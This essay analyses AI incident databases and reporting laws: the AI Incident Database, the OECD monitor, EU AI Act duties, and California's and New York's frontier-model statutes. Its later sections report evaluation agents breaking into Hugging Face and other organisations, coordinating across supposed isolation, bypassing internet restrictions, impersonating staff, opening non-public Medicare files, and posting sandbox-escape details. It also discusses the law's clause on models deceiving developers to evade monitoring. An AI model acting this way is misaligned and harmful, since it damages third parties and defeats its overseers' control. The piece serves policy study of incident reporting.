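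The OECD's monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in November 2026, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. The difference reflects definitions and methods as well as coverage, because the OECD's monitor also counts hazards and processes news data automatically. Adding the two totals would count many events twice.

McGregor accepts that better statistics are necessary. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he argues that without good government figures, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. In his May 2026 talk, he proposed common data fields and "nowcasting", which is estimating the present level of something from incomplete recent data, as epidemiologists do when they estimate current infections before all the test results arrive. Epidemiologists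 have an advantage over AI incident researchers because they often know roughly how many people live in an area and how many took a test.

### What the news leaves out

The database at first held only English reports. Its maintainers introduced multilingual reporting in August 2022, but almost all reports were still in English when Richards and colleagues downloaded the data. More recently, Atherton's searches have helped broaden coverage. In early 2026 he added medical scams from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo, some two or three years old. These additions depend on where one editor chooses to look, so a country may have many recorded incidents simply because he has searched there.

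The lack of information about technical causes is harder to fix. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, a study by Carl Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk in the Uber crash in Tempe. Macrae could draw on investigators' published findings, which don't exist for most incidents.

The maintainers have tried two remedies. They asked companies for responses, with the meagre results described above, and they tried Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy of causes, which also required people to work out each system's goal. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) now call identifying goals time-consuming and speculative, and prefer methods that do not depend on it.

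The database still contains few near misses. In one entry from February 2026, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert led staff towards giving intravenous fluid to a dialysis patient, for whom it might have been unsafe, before a clinician stepped in. A nurse who catches a bad alert usually has little reason to tell a journalist or publish an account of it.

### MIT's risk categories

Some researchers use the AI Incident Database to see which predicted risks have already occurred. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which builds on earlier classifications of AI risks, has one taxonomy for causes and another for areas of harm, such as discrimination and toxic content. Its AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the database's reports by these and other taxonomies, because sorting them by hand would take too long.

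In April 2025 Simon Mylius described a tool of this kind on the AI Incident Database's website. The software and the human reviewers disagreed more often about qualitative categories than about quantities. Their severity ratings for some incidents differed widely, sometimes because the news reports were thin or inconsistent. Mylius advised readers to treat any trends as "illustrative" until more testing was done.

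The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers, who read the reports independently. Even a model that agreed perfectly with the experts could not supply facts that journalists had left out of the reports.

The tracker's charts show changes in severity, national security impact and the number of incidents that would count as high-risk under European law. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the charts come from automated classification of whatever people submitted. They have the same gaps as the AI Incident Database, so they are not independent confirmation of its trends.

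A risk category with no recorded incidents is also hard to interpret. The risk may be very unlikely, journalists may not notice it, or the systems that could cause it may not exist yet. This is a particular problem for research on catastrophes.

### Incidents and catastrophic risk

Atherton describes the dominant threat in the winter's incidents as "industrialized plausibility" rather than "superintelligence". He means cheap, realistic fakes that spread widely while few people check them. That is a good description of the incidents he collected, but it is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because a list of past events will always be weighted towards common harms over unprecedented ones.

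Partly for this reason, much research on catastrophic risk has made little use of incidents. MIRI worked on idealised agents, and Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary robot as their example. Researchers worried about dangerous abilities in new models usually want to find those abilities before release, but the database mostly records harm that happens afterwards.

Some recent incidents are relevant to both groups because the harm came from the testing itself. In incident 1604, OpenAI's models reportedly broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In incident 1613, an Anthropic model reportedly posted details on public websites of how to break out of its restricted test environment. Williams and Yampolskiy had singled out such escapes as a useful guide to how AGI might fail, and researchers now have examples beyond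 laboratory anecdotes.

A short database entry may omit what researchers most need to know. In Incident 1828, AI agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs in October 2026 attempted to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI did not name the models in its report because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. To judge whether more capable models do this more often, researchers would need the model's name, its instructions and the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong.

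### Has a catalogue prevented a harm?

There is plenty of evidence that people cite the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* republishes the database's counts, taken from the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. Atherton says that a Guardian article in February 2026 covered his analysis of deepfake fraud. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor writes that central banks, intergovernmental organisations, companies and researchers rely on the data. This is plausible, but he was asking for money, and "rely" could mean that they redesigned a product because of the data or only that they added a chart to a presentation.

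Teaching provides somewhat stronger evidence. Richards and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Michael Feffer and others, who used the database in an undergraduate machine learning course. The students came away understanding AI harms better and feeling more urgency about them. This shows that reading about incidents can change what future engineers think, but it doesn't show whether they later build safer systems.

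Evidence that catalogues prevent failures would have to show that people read about another organisation's failure and changed a design, test or decision because of it. Organisations often change decisions after incidents, but usually because of the incident itself. Detroit's police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its cars hit two pedestrians. In both cases, the people responsible knew about the incidents without needing a catalogue.

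Aviation has clearer examples, such as the misleading marking at Los Angeles airport. The ASRS alert links a report to the decision to repaint the marking, although nobody can prove that a pilot would otherwise have made a serious mistake.

Trustible, a company that sells software for managing the risks of AI, has tried to create such a link for AI incidents. Kornilova and colleagues explain the method. Searching by the name of a product works badly, because a popular model has incidents from dozens of unrelated uses, and a similar failure may have involved a different model. Trustible compares intended uses instead:

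1. A language model reads about an incident and writes what the system's purpose might have been, as someone could have described it before release.
2. It also reduces a client's description of its own system to a short statement of purpose.
3. The software turns both statements into lists of numbers and looks for close matches, much as Russo and colleagues do with reports.

A company planning a tool that suggests code to programmers could then learn about another tool that reproduced code without a licence, even if the two had different makers and underlying models. This partly solves the problem faced by McGregor's imaginary product manager, who had to think of a danger before she could search for it. She now only has to describe her product, and the software can keep checking new incidents as they arrive.

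Kornilova and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a security flaw in ordinary software exists whether or not anyone exploits it, while many AI systems cause harm only when people use them for something they cannot handle reliably. This contrast is too sharp, since the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software flaw that was deadly only in the Therac-25. But the example also supports their main point, that people need to compare how systems are used as well as what is inside them.

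They acknowledge that finding no match does not mean a system is safe, and that the language model may describe a purpose wrongly. They do not report how often the matches are useful, or name a client that changed its plans because of a match. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the database, although the post says Trustible did not pay for it.

The lack of a named client is only weak evidence that the method has not helped. A company that cancels a risky feature has no accident to account for publicly, and may not want to announce that it nearly released the feature. Kornilova and colleagues also note that companies keep much of their AI systems' documentation confidential. But companies could privately record what they did about each match, and Trustible could publish the totals without naming them.

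## Incident reporting by governments and AI companies, 2023–2026

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. Four named people, including Yampolskiy with 29, had submitted about half of them. Contributors got no reward and relied mostly on news stories, while the people who knew most about a failure usually worked for the company that built or ran the system.

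From 2023, governments tried to get incident reports from AI companies. One reason, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), is that audits before release cannot catch everything, because some of a large model's abilities may emerge only once people are using it.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's experts began work on AI risk and incidents in 2020, and the organisation set up a dedicated expert group in January 2023. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) lists the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, among those the OECD consulted. Officials from the European Commission, the US and Singapore also took part.

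The group settled on its definitions in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
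- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" the kind of harm an AI incident causes. Both terms have a "serious" version for deaths and other grave harm. The worst incidents are called disasters, and they may overwhelm a community's ability to cope.

In an earlier draft, the OECD's experts used self-driving cars as an example. Cars on sale with a known defect were a hazard. If one of them failed to stop at an intersection but hit nobody, that was a near miss, and if it injured someone, that was an incident. The experts later dropped the near-miss category because they could not find an objective way to decide how close an event had come to causing harm. The OECD now counts near misses as hazards.

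The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, so it would class the case of the car that ran the intersection as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard. The database also accepts alleged harm. A 2022 draft of the OECD's definition included "allegedly" in brackets, but the final version leaves it out. The omission makes little difference to a monitor that takes its cases from the news, because the allegations in news stories are usually unproven.

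McGregor and Kevin Paeth helped with the OECD's definitions. The Digital Safety Research Institute, where they worked, says they contributed what they had learned from developing the database. Perset and Aranda thank Paeth for initial research and drafting, and McGregor for feedback, but say the wording is based on the OECD's own earlier note, the European Union's draft AI Act and discussions among the experts.

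Specialists disagree about what the definition covers. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), Agarwal and Nene doubt that a lawsuit over copyrighted training data fits it. Perset and Aranda write that an AI system can cause harm before release, for example through training on proprietary information.

### Software that reads the news

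The OECD launched a trial version of its AI Incidents Monitor in late 2023. Its filters for severity and type of harm follow the stocktaking paper, and its other filters follow the OECD's system for classifying AI. The cases come from Event Registry, a company that collects news articles and groups those about the same event. The OECD does not list the AI Incident Database as a source, but both collections rely on the press and share many of its biases.

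Until November 2024, software looked for sentences that linked two names, such as a carmaker and its driver-assistance system, to an AI incident. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that, in a test, 89 percent of the incidents the software flagged were real and that it found 90 percent of the real ones. The software was much worse at identifying the type of harm, with a combined accuracy score of 57 percent.

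The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process that replaced it:

1. A small language model goes through the summaries of AI-related events and discards those that seem irrelevant.
2. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles about each event. If most articles point to a different category, the event moves to that category.
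4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD gives no accuracy figures for this version. They would be useful because incidents and hazards are rare among the events the models screen. About 1,000 AI-related events arrive each day, and around 10 end up as incidents or hazards. If the models correctly accepted 10 events and wrongly accepted just 1 percent of the other 990, they would add about 10 false entries, which would be about half of the day's additions.

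The page also gives a second daily average of 30, without explaining the difference. The software collects articles on an event for only four days, and trials and official investigations often come much later, so it may treat coverage of them as new events and list one failure more than once.

The OECD does not check the articles' accuracy and has used the monitor mainly to study media coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), for example, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of attention.

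### Twenty-nine questions, seven of them compulsory

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists never hear about. The OECD therefore designed a reporting form that companies, victims and officials in any country could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists four sources for the form: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents Monitor, the OECD's classification of AI systems and its portal for product recalls.

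They found 88 possible criteria in the four sources and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three sources, and the other 19 added details they considered essential. From the AI Incident Database, they examined CSET's taxonomy of harms and Pittaras and McGregor's taxonomy of causes. They also thought the OECD could learn how to run an open reporting system from the database's process for vetting submissions.

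Only seven of the 29 items are compulsory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system was related to the event
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional. This makes sense for victims, who may not know which model a shop or hospital was using. But without the name, an official cannot easily tell that reports from two countries concern the same model. CVE numbers solve this problem for security flaws. Steps to reproduce the failure are also optional, although such steps finally convinced the Therac-25's maker that its machine was at fault.

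Developers have the missing information, so a government could require more from them than from the public. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting countries make more items compulsory. The framework itself does not require anyone to report incidents. In September 2025 the OECD was still developing the system for open submissions.

### Four legal duties

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk.

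California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Position in November 2026 |
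|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | Little practical effect yet |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025 |
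| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

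Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the main wording of Article 73, and The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* sets out its three time limits. The 15-day limit is a maximum, because the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. US aviation law similarly restricts moving wreckage.

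Article 73 will probably have little effect until the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, because it binds only providers of those systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed those duties, which are in a different chapter of the Act, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the article's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, when the amendments took effect.

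Companies must report serious incidents involving the largest models "without undue delay", which is vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### Near misses and the law

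In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission defined a serious incident as one that leads, "might have led or might lead" to death or other grave harm. That would have covered near misses. The final version, which Agarwal and Nene quote, covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
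- a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A company that stops its system just before it kills someone therefore has no duty under Article 73 to report it.

Participants in the OECD's 2022 workshops warned that compulsory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering information, so officials would hear less about near misses. This was an argument for leaving near misses out of the reporting duty. The EU removed them, but the AI Act does not set up a voluntary system like ASRS, which gets near-miss reports from pilots by promising confidentiality and some protection from penalties.

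California's definition is narrower still in some ways. A critical safety incident is one of these four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
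- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The fourth event is unusual because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. It closely resembles the deception that MIRI warned about in 2014. But the developer has to notice the deception and judge whether it materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so two honest companies could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour.

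To reduce this sort of uncertainty for Article 73, the European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 on what counts as a serious incident, with a template for reports (Latham & Watkins). According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU also wants its reporting to fit with the OECD's monitor. The influence has gone both ways, since the OECD had based its definition partly on the draft AI Act.

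### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The most detailed company reports of 2026 were about agents that reached systems outside their tests. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, published their own reports the same day.

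METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion depends on records of what the agents wrote, so an entry based on news stories could hardly have included it.

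METR's review is the closest thing among these cases to an aviation investigation, but METR has none of the NTSB's legal powers and presumably had to rely on OpenAI for most of the records. It also described its investigation as brief. Still, two outside organisations examined the case, which is more than happened after any of the Therac-25 overdoses at the time.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. By 9 September, Reuters had reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. These were Anthropic's accounts of its own models, and METR's review did not cover them.

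In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. It also reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and published its account within about five days.

These reports are far more informative than the company responses that Richards and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database. But the companies chose what to describe, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar events went unnoticed or unpublished.

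The law probably did not require most of these disclosures. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the OECD's definition of an incident if it harmed the company's property or finances, or broke laws that protect them. Under California's law, however, a break-in that kills or injures nobody counts as an incident only if it reaches the catastrophic level or involves a kind of deception the law specifies. The attack, as publicly described, does not obviously meet either test.

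### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI found out, whichever day in August that was. If it found out on 1 August, that took 44 days, and telling the government took another 40. If it found out on 31 August, the two periods were 74 and 10 days.

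The table applies the deadlines as if each had covered this case and had started when OpenAI found out.

| Deadline | Would telling the government on 10 September have met it? |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | No |
| 5 days (EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach) | No |
| 15 days (California, and the EU's general limit) | Only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August |

In fact, probably none of these rules applied:

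- **New York.** The RAISE Act was not yet in force.
- **California.** SB 53 was in force, but opening files does not by itself cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The duty could have arisen only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.
- **EU, Article 73.** The incident happened in Australia, and the article covers high-risk systems on the EU market.
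- **EU, Article 55.** This is the least clear, because it attaches to the model rather than to a particular use. But a serious incident requires one of the four listed harms, and the rights in question are those protected by EU law. Access to Australian files would be unlikely to qualify unless it also caused serious harm of another kind.

Even if these laws had applied, the developer would have reported to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or New York. None of the four duties requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. Australian privacy law can require an organisation to report a serious breach of personal information it holds, but the organisation can do so only if it notices the breach.

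A shorter deadline would also not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found out. All the fixed deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or determines that it has occurred. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. To address this, a law would have to require developers to keep and regularly check records of what their agents do outside the company. A regulator could then ask when the company should have known, as well as when it did.

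### Confidential or public reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services can share them with other parts of government and, from January 2027, must publish an anonymised summary each year. The EU's authorities must also protect confidential information and trade secrets. In contrast, anyone can read the AI Incident Database.

Confidential reports can contain more than public ones. A developer may be willing to tell a regulator which weakness an agent exploited while other companies are still fixing it, and publishing this information too early could help attackers. Participants in the OECD's workshops also thought that voluntary reporting would work only if companies trusted the people receiving the reports, because reports could damage the companies' reputations. Agarwal and Nene suggest that fears about data privacy keep some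 people from reporting, and recommend laws that require or encourage reporting.

But a confidential report helps prevent further harm only if the recipient warns others, as the Therac-25 overdoses showed. An annual summary is also slow, since one published in January 2027 would appear more than six months after an incident in June 2026. Because the names are removed, other organisations might not realise they use the same model.

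ASRS avoids much of this problem through its alerts and public database, but it would be hard to copy for frontier AI. So many pilots file reports that a single report is difficult to trace to the person who filed it, whereas only a handful of companies train the largest models. Anyone who read an anonymous report about hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models would quickly guess whose agents they were.

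Another advantage of public reports is that victims can publish them without the developer's permission. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The dates do not show that the disclosure led to OpenAI's finding, but a public notice gives every developer a reason to check its records. Epoch AI likewise published an account when agents targeted its website in October.

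The OECD's workshop participants expected most reports to come from people harmed by AI rather than from companies, and wanted ways for whistleblowers to report too. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. These provisions matter most where a company has an incentive to decide that an event falls just outside the definition.

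Confidential reporting suits the first days of an incident, when the affected organisation and the authorities need technical details that there are good reasons not to publish. Those reasons are much weaker once the weakness has been fixed, and a public report can then tell other developers and researchers what happened, which model was involved and how long it went unnoticed. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published that kind of account within about six weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so organisations could probably meet a requirement to publish one within a few months.
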